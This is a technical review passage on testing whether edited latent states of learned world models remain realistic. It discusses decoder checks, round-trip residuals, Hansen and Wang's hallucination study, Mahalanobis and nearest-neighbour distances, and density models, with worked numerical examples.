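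With a generative decoder, it also helps to decode the same latent several times. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) trains a diffusion model that takes a representation and random noise and generates different natural-looking images with the same representation. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses this method and treats whatever stays the same across the images as part of the representation, and whatever varies as missing from it. If ten decodings of an edited latent put the ball in ten different places, the latent no longer determines where the ball is. But a feature can stay the same without being encoded in the latent. If every training image had a grey floor, all ten decodings will have one too, whether or not the latent encodes the floor.

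### Judging a decoder before trusting its pictures

Researchers who train a decoder afterwards, on frozen latents, should measure its errors before using it to judge anything else.

*LePlanner* compares its decoders with a baseline that always outputs the average training image. This baseline is fairly strong because most pixels in a simple scene are background, which the average image nearly matches.

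| Decoder and test frames | Decoder's squared error | Average image's squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, held-out episodes | 0.00000597 | 0.00193 | 324 |
| PushT, frames split at random from the stored data | 0.000678 | 0.00482 | 7.1 |
| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 |

The decoder for TwoRooms, in which an agent walks through a doorway, is almost exact, so an odd picture probably reflects an odd latent. The decoder for the block-pushing task PushT is much weaker. It beats the average image by only about half as much on fresh frames as on test frames from a random split, probably because a random split puts nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets.

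To separate the decoder's errors from the world model's, *LePlanner* sets out three rows of pictures:

1. the real frames;
2. the real frames after encoding and decoding;
3. the decoded predictions of the world model.

The first two rows don't use the dynamics model, so any difference between them comes from encoding and decoding. Differences between the second and third rows come from errors in the prediction. In one TwoRooms episode, the first two rows agreed throughout, but in the third row the agent got stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway. Because the decoder was accurate in the second row, this mistake can be attributed to the world model.

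For an edited latent, the third row becomes the image decoded from that latent. If a simulator can render the altered scene, that render supplies the first two rows. Otherwise, the only real frame is the one from before the edit, which shows how well the decoder reconstructs the original scene but not what the edited image should look like.

A decoder can also add things that are missing from the latent. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained LeWAM, a model that predicts both future latents and robot actions. They gave every scene moving distractors that had no effect on the task, such as two grey boxes next to a robot arm. Then they froze the model and trained a plain convolutional decoder on its latents. In PushT, the decoded block was in the right place but its rotation was blurred, and the distractors were almost completely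 missing from the predicted frames. In the robot-arm task Lift, the grey boxes were sometimes missing and sometimes in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues think the decoder made up the misplaced boxes.

They also fitted linear probes to the latents. On held-out data, the probes recovered none of the variation in the distractors' positions in either task (R² of 0.00). For the positions and angles that matter to the task, R² was 0.81 in PushT and 0.42 in Lift. So the distractors are missing from the decoded pictures because the latent lacks that information, and the misplaced boxes most likely come from the decoder's training on scenes that always contained boxes. This isn't conclusive, because linear probes can miss information that a latent encodes nonlinearly. Still, a probe is an easy way to check what a decoded picture appears to show. For an edit, it should be a different probe from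 the one that supplied the edit direction, since moving a latent along a probe's weights automatically changes that probe's output.

### Measuring the decoder's uncertainty

Some VAE decoders output a variance for each pixel along with its value. High variance could in principle flag an unfamiliar latent, but *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) found that the variance estimates of the generators then in use were poor. Syrota and colleagues explain that a neural network's variance output doesn't automatically grow as latents move away from the training data. A common remedy is a special kind of network that forces the variance to grow, but it tends to fail beyond a handful of latent dimensions.

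Their alternative is to train several decoders with one encoder. The decoders start from different random weights, and each batch of images trains one randomly chosen decoder. To score a latent, the researcher decodes it with every decoder, takes the standard deviation of each pixel across the decoders, and averages over the pixels. In a test with handwritten digits and a two-dimensional latent space, this score generally rose with distance from the encoded digits.

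The score probably still understates the uncertainty. Syrota and colleagues used it to draw paths through latent space that were meant to stay close to the data, but the paths strayed more than they had hoped. They suspect that the decoders' outputs are too similar because the decoders were all trained on the same images. For a finished world model, a researcher could likewise train several decoders on the frozen latents. But nothing makes the decoders' outputs differ over properties that never appear in a frame, so the score may miss an edit to the ball's velocity.

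### The round-trip test

The round-trip check is stricter than looking at the picture. Its score is the round-trip residual:

u = ‖z − Encode(Decode(z))‖.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Decode the edited latent z into an image.
2. Encode that image to get a second latent, z′.
3. Compute u, the length of the difference between z and z′.
4. Compute u in the same way for natural latents from held-out trajectories, and take a threshold from them.
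5. If the comparison covers scenes with very different amounts of movement, divide each residual by the typical movement of its scene.

Suppose an edit puts the ball at x = 1.02, slightly into the right-hand wall. The decoder has only learned to render balls inside the box, so it renders this one touching the wall, at x = 1.00. The encoder then returns 1.00 for that image, so the distance between the original and re-encoded positions is u = 0.02. If 95% of natural latents move by at most 0.005 when decoded and re-encoded, the edited latent is suspect, even though its image looks normal.

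A small residual is easier to interpret than a large one. Because z′ is an encoder output, a small residual shows that z is close to something the encoder can produce. A large residual may mean that z is unrealistic, or that the decoder discarded part of a realistic latent. The residuals of natural latents show how often the decoder does this.

The Euclidean distance between two of Dreamer's discrete codes that differ in k of the 32 variables is always √(2k), regardless of the encoder's uncertainty about those variables. The probabilities that the encoder assigns to the original code after the round trip are more informative.

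### Why natural latents don't return exactly

Even with a well-trained encoder and decoder, natural latents may not have residuals near zero. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, showed that an ordinary VAE's encoder may fail to recover the latent from which its own decoder generated an image, even when that image is typical. Training constrains the encoder only on the training images, so even a perfect training score doesn't determine its output on other images. When Cemgil and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured handwritten digit, the image gradually drifted.

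Cemgil and colleagues also give conditions under which the round trip would be exact. The encoder must match the distribution over latents that the decoder implies for each image, the latent must have fewer dimensions than the image, the decoder's noise must shrink to zero, and different latents must give different images. More favourably, *Embrace the Gap* (2022) shows that as a VAE's decoder noise goes to zero, the mean output of the best possible encoder approaches the exact inverse of the decoder. But a real encoder learns from a limited set of images, and a decoded edit may look unlike any of them. The toy decoder also breaks the last of Cemgil's conditions, since latents that differ only in velocity give the same picture.

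The residual of an edited latent means little without a baseline. A researcher needs to compare it with the residuals of natural latents from the same stage of a rollout and with the residual of the same latent before the edit. If the residual was already high before the edit, the decoder may render that scene badly.

Cemgil and colleagues reduce the inconsistency by also training the encoder on images that the decoder generates. A researcher could retrain a copy of the encoder this way to get a tighter baseline, but should generate the images only from natural latents. If the encoder also learned to recover edited latents, the test would miss the out-of-distribution edits it is meant to detect.

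### Memory that a frame cannot restore

The round trip is harder to do when the model's state includes memory. DreamerV3's encoder needs the memory h as well as the image, so the researcher has to decide which memory to give it.

The test doesn't check h if the encoder is given the edited state's own h, which is the natural choice. Suppose an edit makes h encode a ball moving at 2.5 instead of 0.05. The decoded image still shows the ball at x = 0.30, so the encoder returns nearly the same z and the residual is close to zero. The state passes the test even though the ball leaves the box on the next step.

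An empty memory doesn't solve the problem, because no single frame shows how fast the ball was moving. If the toy encoder defaults to a velocity of zero, a natural latent with a velocity of 0.05 has a residual of 0.05. An edit that raises the velocity to 0.07 looks ordinary if natural speeds go up to 0.10. The test would still flag a velocity of 2.5, but it could not distinguish a sensible edit at a normal speed from one that contradicts the ball's history.

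In the toy latent, velocity is part of z, so a third option is to encode the picture with the memory from before the edit. The encoder then returns the old velocity of 0.05, and the residual equals the size of the edit. Natural latents are consistent with their memory and have residuals near zero, so the test would reject almost any change of velocity, including a realistic one.

How much this matters depends on the model. To find how an edit's effect persists, Yao and colleagues reset one part of the later state at a time to its unedited value and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In DIAMOND, the effect persisted through the most recent generated frame, which a decoded picture shows. In DreamerV3, it persisted through the recurrent memory, which a one-frame round trip doesn't test. In STORM, it persisted through both.

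A short clip can recover some of the information missing from a single frame. The researcher runs the model forward for a few steps from the edited state, decodes each step, and encodes the resulting frames in order. If the edit set the velocity to 0.07, the ball should appear at 0.37, 0.44 and 0.51, and an encoder that takes those frames together can recover the speed. But this tests the dynamics model along with the latent. If the recovered speed is the old value of 0.05, the dynamics model may have discarded the edit, since rollouts are known to drift back towards states like those in the training data.

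### Hansen and Wang's study of 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026) ran the largest test of the round-trip residual in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match reality. To study when this happens, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video with the true actions and rewards) from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They trained on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

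The world model has 350 million parameters and largely follows Dreamer 4. The encoder and decoder, with 50 million parameters each, are trained first and then frozen. A dynamics model with 250 million parameters predicts the next latent from earlier latents and actions, starting from random noise and removing it in a few steps.

Hansen and Wang distinguish three types of failure:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the scene wrong before any prediction. In their example, the model receives a maze with an unfamiliar layout. The decoded image has the agent and the goal in the right places, but the walls belong to a different maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze.
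- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The video looks fine, but the agent does much the same thing whatever the controls say.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout comes to include impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A clean decoded image can be misleading. In the maze example, all the parts of the scene are realistic, and only a comparison with the real frame reveals that the walls are wrong. The round trip could also miss this error. If the encoder gave the new maze exactly the same latent as an old one, decoding and re-encoding would return that latent unchanged, and the residual would be zero.

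In practice, the encoder and decoder did much worse on held-out tasks. Hansen and Wang measured image quality by PSNR, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels (dB) correspond to a tenfold difference in squared error. Reconstructions scored 38.3 dB on ten training tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten held-out tasks, so the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the held-out tasks. The residual, divided by scene motion, also rose, from 1.3 on the training tasks to 3.9 on the held-out ones.

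Retraining showed that much of the problem was in the encoder and decoder. Retraining only the dynamics model, on 50 trajectories of random actions per task, left rollouts on the held-out tasks 11.3 dB worse than repeating the last frame. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well made the rollouts 2.7 dB better than that baseline and reduced the residual from 4.2 to 1.2.

### Three scores for predicting bad rollouts

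Hansen and Wang tested three scores that need no labels or extra training. The first is the round-trip residual of the predicted next latent. The second is flow instability. The dynamics model removes noise in several steps and estimates the final latent at each one, and flow instability measures how much this estimate changes during the second half of the steps. The third is inter-seed variance, which measures how much predictions from the same history and action differ when the random noise changes.

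The residual applies to the edited latent itself, while the other two apply to the model's next prediction from it. Hansen and Wang interpret the inter-seed variance as epistemic uncertainty, but it must include some aleatoric uncertainty, because a good model of a random event should also give different results for different seeds.

All three scores were higher in scenes with more movement, whether or not the model was wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divided each score by m, the root mean square change in the latent from one step to the next, averaged over the task. Within a single task, this doesn't change the ranking of edited latents, because they all have the same m, but it matters when a threshold has to work across several tasks.

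On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks, all three scores had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so higher scores went with worse rollouts. Quality was the PSNR of the rollout minus the PSNR from repeating the last frame. AUROCs were also computed for two kinds of failure: "ignored actions", where shuffling the actions raised the prediction error by no more than 10%, and "diverged scenes", where the rollout was no better than repeating the last frame.

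| Score | AUROC, ignored action | AUROC, diverged scene |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training latents | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Flow instability, not divided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

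The residual was the best score for ignored actions, which is surprising for a test that involves no action. But for diverged scenes, scene motion alone did slightly better than the residual, although Hansen and Wang write that their scores consistently beat scene motion. This is probably due to how they measured quality. When little moves, repeating the last frame is almost perfect and hard to beat, so these tasks count as diverged more often. Dividing by a small m also raises all three scores in these tasks. Some of the correlation of −0.80 may therefore reflect how much the scenes move rather than how unrealistic the latents are.

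The AUROCs also come from results aggregated by task, so they measure how well a score identifies tasks on which the model does badly, but testing an edit requires identifying bad latents within one task. The closest evidence for that is a set of maps for four tasks, in which the residual was highest where training data were sparse, especially near the edge of the region the agent had visited.

Two further experiments support the link with missing data. Training the model equally on every task, instead of in proportion to each task's number of frames, lowered all three scores and improved rollouts by 0.88 dB. Hansen and Wang also used the residual to choose which new data to collect on the held-out tasks, and it evidently helped find situations worth learning from. After retraining on 50 trajectories per task collected this way, the model's planning score was 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1,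 compared with 0.228 after retraining on random actions and 0.362 on expert play.

None of these experiments used edited latents. Errors in predicted latents come from the dynamics model, whereas an edit moves the latent in a direction the researcher chose, which the decoder may ignore. Researchers should therefore test the residual on random edits, and on native counterfactuals if a simulator is available, before relying on it for edits.

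## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

Distance scores compare an edited latent with a set of reference latents without using a decoder, so they can detect a change in velocity that no single image would show. The simplest is the Euclidean distance from the reference mean, which treats every direction alike even though latents vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance relative to the data's spread in each direction, including correlations between dimensions.

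### The formula and a worked example

Let z be the edited latent, m the mean of the reference latents, and S their covariance matrix. The diagonal of S contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(z) = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m).

Suppose a latent has two coordinates, the horizontal position of a ball and that of its shadow, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Ball and shadow nearly always move together, with a correlation of 0.9, so

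S = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and S⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

Now take two edits that start from the mean. Adding (1, 1) moves both ball and shadow to the right, while adding (1, −1) moves the ball right and the shadow left. The edits are equally long, and both leave each coordinate one standard deviation from its mean. Their squared distances are very different:

- D²(1, 1) = (1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1)/0.19 = 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05
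- D²(1, −1) = (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1)/0.19 = 3.8/0.19 = 20

If the reference latents are Gaussian, about 59% have a squared distance above 1.05, but only about 1 in 22,000 has a squared distance above 20. The second edit is suspect because it breaks the correlation.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the score as a sum over the eigenvectors of S, which are directions along which the data vary independently of one another (in the sense of zero correlation):

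D²(z) = Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ,

where aᵢ is the displacement along direction i and λᵢ is the variance there. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the direction where ball and shadow move together and 0.1 along the direction where they separate. Both edits have a squared length of 2, so their scores are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1.

To test an edit with this score, a researcher would:

1. Collect reference latents from the same stage of processing as the edit, and split them by trajectory into fitting and calibration sets.
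2. Compute m and S from the fitting set.
3. Regularise S, so that small errors in it don't produce huge errors in its inverse.
4. Compute D² for the calibration latents and take a conformal threshold from those scores.
5. Score the latent before and after the edit, along with random edits of the same length.

### Origins in image classification

Lee et al. (2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They gave each class its own mean but used one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They argued that the features might be roughly Gaussian because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a classifier of the same form as a neural network's softmax output layer. This argument doesn't carry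 over to a world model, which usually has no such classifier.

One test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to detect photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain Mahalanobis distance rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, the classifier's confidence rejected 32.5%, and ODIN, a leading method at the time, rejected 86.6%. Adding a small adjustment to the input image and a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis result to 96.4%. An edited latent has no input image to adjust, so the plain distance's 54.5% is the closer precedent.

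Later work found that the score's reliability depends heavily on the network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it on 44 image classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the score wrongly accepted 19.7% of unfamiliar images on the best network and 95.5% on the worst. Janiak's group also found large differences between networks, which classification accuracy did not reliably predict. Good results on one world model are therefore weak evidence that the score will work on another.

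### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix is easy to estimate when the data have few dimensions. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) fits a covariance for ten variables using about 2.9 million states from 9,900 simulated accidents. A 192-dimensional latent has 18,528 separate variances and covariances, and a researcher may have only a few hundred independent trajectories to estimate them from.

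With 100 reference latents, the covariance matrix S has zero variance in at least 93 of the 192 directions, so it has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives these directions zero weight, so an edit along any of them adds nothing to the score, even though no reference latent differs from the mean in that direction. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) warns that the pseudo-inverse may harm detection.

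Even when S is invertible, it can be a poor estimate. If we fit a 192-dimensional Gaussian to 400 independent latents, those 400 have an average D² of about 192, but new latents from the same distribution average about 373. A threshold taken from the fitted latents, or from a textbook table for Gaussian data, would reject nearly every normal latent. Calibrating on held-out latents corrects the threshold, but noise in S still makes the score worse at detecting bad edits.

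Shrinkage reduces this noise by mixing S with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

S_γ = (1 − γ)S + γ(tr(S)/d)I,

where d is the number of dimensions, tr(S) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix, and γ is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses γ to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated covariance. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't optimise the detection of bad edits. In the example with the shadow, γ = 0.1 lowers the score of the bad edit from 20 to 10.5 and raises that of the good edit only from 1.05 to 1.1.

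Another fix is to drop the directions with the least variance, as *ReMaD* (2026) does, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies irrelevant features. But a broken correlation shows up in those same directions. In the example, the direction in which ball and shadow move together has 95% of the total variance, so a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would drop the other direction and give the bad edit a score of zero.

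Image classifiers show the same conflict. In one network that Janiak's group examined, most of the detection ability came from the low-variance directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that shrinkage can also suppress the signal if the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs lies in directions with very little variance. It's worth computing the score with several amounts of shrinkage to see whether the verdict on an edit changes.

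Outliers in the reference set can also lower the score of a bad edit by inflating the variance. Suppose 1% of the reference latents put the shadow far from the ball, five units from the mean along the low-variance direction, with half on each side. The variance in that direction rises from 0.1 to about 0.35, and the score of the bad edit falls from 20 to 5.7. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) proposes adjusting the covariance for each new input to counter the effect of outliers. A simpler precaution is to inspect the reference latents with the highest scores, especially when they come from rollouts.

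### Choosing what to fit

A single Gaussian suits latents that form one roughly elliptical cloud. If an agent moves between two rooms whose latents form separate clusters, the overall mean may correspond to a position inside the wall. Giving each room its own mean, as Lee's group did for image classes, avoids this. World models have no class labels, but tasks, game levels or clusters found by an algorithm can replace them. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes an earlier method, MDX, that groups a policy network's features by action.

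The groups can also separate kinds of outcome. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a monitor for a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one world model on successful inspections and another on known failures, set a threshold for each, and classed a video as anomalous only if its scores exceeded both thresholds. Mahalanobis distance was one of seven scores they considered. A researcher who edits a latent to represent a failure could likewise compare it with real failures, since the edited latent may be realistic even if it is unlike any success.

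Setting a separate threshold for each time step won't fully correct for a mean and covariance fitted to the whole episode. But 100 trajectories give only 100 latents per step, too few to estimate a separate 192-dimensional covariance for each one. A reasonable compromise is to estimate a separate mean for each step and share one covariance across steps.

Some latents are grids of tokens, each describing a patch of the image. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder, has 196 tokens of 384 numbers each. A full covariance for all 75,264 numbers would have about 2.8 billion separate entries. A diagonal covariance keeps only the variances, so it would give the two edits to ball and shadow the same score of 2. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) used a diagonal covariance as a baseline, and a score network beat it in both test environments.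 Fitting a separate full covariance to each token preserves correlations within a patch but misses conflicts between patches, such as a ball that appears in two places.

Researchers can also normalise latents by dividing each one by its length. Müller and Hein found that in networks where the Mahalanobis score did badly, feature lengths often varied far more than a Gaussian predicts. Images with short feature vectors, including some of a single colour, tended to be accepted whether or not they were familiar. Normalising lowered the average rate of wrongly accepted images across the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. Janiak and colleagues generalised this by dividing by the length raised to a power β, and chose β using only familiar data.

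Normalising an edited latent removes information about its length. If an edit doubles every number in a latent, the normalised vector doesn't change, though the dynamics model may never have received a latent of that length. A researcher who normalises should therefore test the length separately.

### Where the score misleads

Suppose two coordinates encode a block's rotation as the cosine and sine of its angle, and all angles are equally common. The reference latents lie on a ring of radius 1, each coordinate has variance 1/2, and every real latent has D² = 2. The centre of the ring has D² = 0, even though it doesn't correspond to any angle. A researcher could produce this point by averaging the latents of a block facing left and a block facing right. Replacing any latent with the reference mean, a common way to remove information, also gives D² = 0, the best possible score.

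Rejecting latents with unusually low scores would catch a latent at the centre of this ring. In a 192-dimensional latent, however, the ring contributes only 2 to a typical score of 192, so a latent at the centre would not score low enough to be rejected.

Nearly constant directions cause the opposite error. Suppose an edit of length 1 follows a probe's weights and has a component of 0.01 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001. That component alone adds (0.01/0.001)² = 100 to D². If the dynamics model's predictions don't depend on that direction, the edit fails the test because of a displacement that has no effect on them.

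D² doesn't depend on the dynamics model, so a large value may be what Grant and colleagues call harmless divergence. To check, a researcher can find the directions that contribute most to D², undo the edit along those directions only, and run the model again. If the prediction hardly changes, the part of the edit that made D² large had little effect on it.

A small distance can be just as misleading. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* notes that an incorrect rollout can stay close to the training states.

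The score is also poorly suited to categorical codes like Dreamer's. The numbers in each block of a valid code always add up to 1, so S has zero variance in at least one direction per block. With the pseudo-inverse, an edit that breaks this rule adds nothing to the score in those directions. The average code again scores zero, even though it isn't valid. The nuclear-accident study excluded its binary variables for the related reason that covariance isn't meaningful for them.

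One alternative is to score the class probabilities from which Dreamer samples its code. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested which parts of DreamerV3's state contain readable information about task-relevant quantities. Only the posterior probabilities did so in every trained model; the sampled code, the most likely code and the deterministic memory did not. The probabilities still aren't Gaussian, and the memory needs its own test because later predictions depend on it.

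### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from an edited latent to the k-th closest latent in the reference set. It makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. With 100 reference latents spaced evenly around the ring, any point on the ring is within 0.032 of a reference latent, while the centre is 1 away from all of them. The score also works when the data form separate clusters.

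The nearest-neighbour distance depends on how densely the reference set samples each region. If the ball spends 99% of its time in the left half of the box, reference latents from the right half are sparse, and a normal state on the right may score higher than a slightly unrealistic one on the left. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd reference latent, but it penalises rare situations. If the reference set contains only five bounces and k is 10, the tenth neighbour of a normal bounce must come from another situation.

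The researcher should leave the trajectory that supplied the original latent out of the neighbour search. Otherwise, the edited latent's nearest neighbour may be its own unedited version, and the score would measure only the size of the edit. The distance also depends on the unit of each coordinate, so it often makes sense to rescale the latents first, or to measure the distance to each neighbour with S⁻¹.

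With a million reference latents of 192 numbers each, exact nearest-neighbour search takes about 192 million multiplications per score, compared with about 37,000 for D². That is practical for a few hundred edits but slow inside a planner that scores many rollouts.

This flexibility has not made kNN the better score in published tests. In Müller and Hein's comparison, kNN wrongly accepted 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average, more than Mahalanobis distance did with or without normalising. In Ward and colleagues' cable-plugging experiment, nearest-neighbour distance detected far fewer failures than the world model's uncertainty did.

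Yu and colleagues used kNN to filter the steering commands of a random driver in their obstacle simulation. With the ordinary world model, 60% of 200 runs were safe using kNN, compared with 91% using a density model and 38% using ensemble disagreement. On a real robot, 24% of 50 runs succeeded with kNN. They suggest that real scenes vary too much for a stored set of latents to cover.

The problem was partly that the world model responded weakly to steering. When Yu and colleagues trained it to respond more strongly, the share of safe runs with the kNN filter rose to 80% in simulation and 38% on the robot.

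### Latents trained to be Gaussian

LeWorldModel seems well suited to Mahalanobis distance because its training pushes the latents towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. If this worked perfectly, the mean m would be zero and the covariance S would be the identity matrix, so D² would be the squared length of the latent. We would not need to estimate S, and the latents would have no rings, separate clusters or nearly constant directions.

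The training does bring latents closer to this ideal. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, trained versions of the model on TwoRooms and measured how far held-out latents departed from a Gaussian. The statistic, for which lower values mean closer to Gaussian, was 2.83 with LeWorldModel's regulariser and 42.63 without a regulariser.

The match is harder to achieve in simple environments. Maes and colleagues suggest this as a reason for LeWorldModel's relatively poor planning on TwoRooms, where the scene has few degrees of freedom. Four numbers determine the state of our ball in the box. If the encoder smoothly maps each state to one 192-dimensional latent, the latents form a surface with at most four dimensions. Projections of that surface may look like bell curves, but most latents of normal length lie off it, and D² can't detect them. A kNN score is more likely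 to detect them, because a latent off the surface may be far from every reference latent.

When latents have the same variance in every direction, Mahalanobis distance also loses the sensitivity to direction that made it useful in the first example. With S equal to the identity matrix, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both score 2. More generally, if a latent starts at the mean, a carefully chosen edit and a random edit of the same length get the same score.

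High dimension makes the score even less sensitive. For an exact 192-dimensional Gaussian, D² averages 192, and 95% of latents score below about 225. If a latent scores 192 and is at the mean along the edit direction, shifting it five standard deviations in that direction raises its score to only 217. It still passes the 95% threshold, though fewer than one latent in a million would be that far from the mean in a given direction. Comparing the latent's position along the edit direction, ŵᵀz, with the same quantity in held-out latents detects an excessive step that the full distance misses.

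*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that the regulariser doesn't make the encoder equally sensitive to changes in every direction. So even if the latent distribution is Gaussian overall, the same latent distance may correspond to a large movement of the ball in one place and a small one in another.

Conditioning on time may also be necessary. According to *CARE-WM* (2026), the regulariser compares latents with a Gaussian separately at each position in a training window. These positions don't correspond to stages of an episode, so latents from early and late in an episode may still differ.

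Jang and Ryoo's work suggests a way to use the Gaussian structure for transitions. They assume that successive latents z and z′ are jointly Gaussian and that z′ depends on the past only through z. Then z′ has mean Az and covariance I − AAᵀ, where A is a matrix fitted to recorded transitions. They use this result for planning, but it also gives a Mahalanobis distance for a transition:

(z′ − Az)ᵀ(I − AAᵀ)⁻¹(z′ − Az).

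For a single coordinate with A = 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A latent that stays at 1 has a squared transition distance of 0.1²/0.19 ≈ 0.05, while one that jumps from 1 to −1 has 1.9²/0.19 = 19. Both positions are equally typical on their own, so only the transition score reveals the jump. Because Jang and Ryoo fit A without using actions, an unusual but valid action could also produce a high score. They add that their assumptions may not hold for tasks with a lot of physical contact.

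Vakalis found a prediction error in LeWorldModel that a distance over the whole latent could easily miss. In a simulated running task, Vakalis changed the motor commands and compared the model's predicted effect five steps later with the effect in the simulator. For three trained models, the predicted and real changes in the full latent had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that represented the runner's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed, and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

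## Density models trained on latents

Mahalanobis distance works best when the reference latents form one or a few elliptical clouds. A density model learns the shape of the data from examples, so it can in principle fit a ring or a curved surface. The usual choices are normalising flows, autoencoders and score networks. Each gives a number that a researcher can calibrate on held-out trajectories.

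### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network f that maps latents to a standard Gaussian. Because f is invertible, the density of a latent follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂z|.

The first term is the Gaussian log density at the mapped latent, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z. Training adjusts f to raise the average log p(z) of the reference latents. The score is −log p(z), so a high score means an improbable latent.

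The determinant of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so flows use layers that make it easy to compute. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual type, the affine coupling layer. It splits the vector into two halves and leaves one unchanged. A network uses the unchanged half to compute how to scale and shift the other.

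One such layer is enough for the ball and its shadow, whose positions b and s have a correlation of 0.9. The layer keeps b and replaces s with (s − 0.9b)/√0.19. The good edit (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.23), with a squared length of 1.05, and the bad edit (1, −1) becomes (1, −4.36), with a squared length of 20. These squared lengths equal the Mahalanobis scores. A flow improves on those scores when the relation between ball and shadow changes with the ball's position, because the network can compute a different shift for each position.

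Flows have mostly served as baselines in world-model research, as in Ward and colleagues' cable-plugging experiment and Seo and colleagues' work on UNISafe. They need continuous latents, so they don't suit Dreamer's categorical codes.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder trained on latents compresses each latent into a shorter vector and reconstructs the original from it. The score is the squared reconstruction error. Unlike the round-trip residual, this score doesn't involve an image, so editing the ball's velocity can change it.

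Reconstruction error is only a proxy for density. Suppose a linear autoencoder stores the ball and shadow coordinates as a single number, the position along the direction in which they vary together. It reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), a squared error of 2. But it also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, although no reference latent is near it. The error measures how far a latent lies from the surface the autoencoder has learned, so it may be low for a latent that is on that surface but far from the reference latents.

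If the shorter vector is still too large, a flexible autoencoder can learn to copy any input, including out-of-distribution data, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). The review reports better results from a smaller autoencoder with a flow trained on its shorter vectors. In the example, the reconstruction error would be high for (1, −1), and the flow would assign a low density to (100, 100).

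### Score networks

In statistics, the "score" of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. A score network learns this gradient by removing noise. The researcher adds Gaussian noise to a real latent, z̃ = z + σε, and trains the network to output −ε/σ, which points from the noisy latent back to the clean one. The best possible output, s(z̃), is the gradient of the log density of the noisy latents. By Tweedie's formula, the average clean latent that could have produced z̃ is

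z̃ + σ²s(z̃).

The length of s can be used as a detection score, and its direction suggests a correction. Suppose an edit moves the ball one unit to the right and leaves the shadow where it was, giving (1, 0). With σ² = 0.1, an ideal network would correct this to (0.725, 0.225), moving the ball back and the shadow forward. The correction indicates that the shadow should have moved too, which can't be determined from a single distance. If the correction mainly reverses an edit, the edit step was probably too long.

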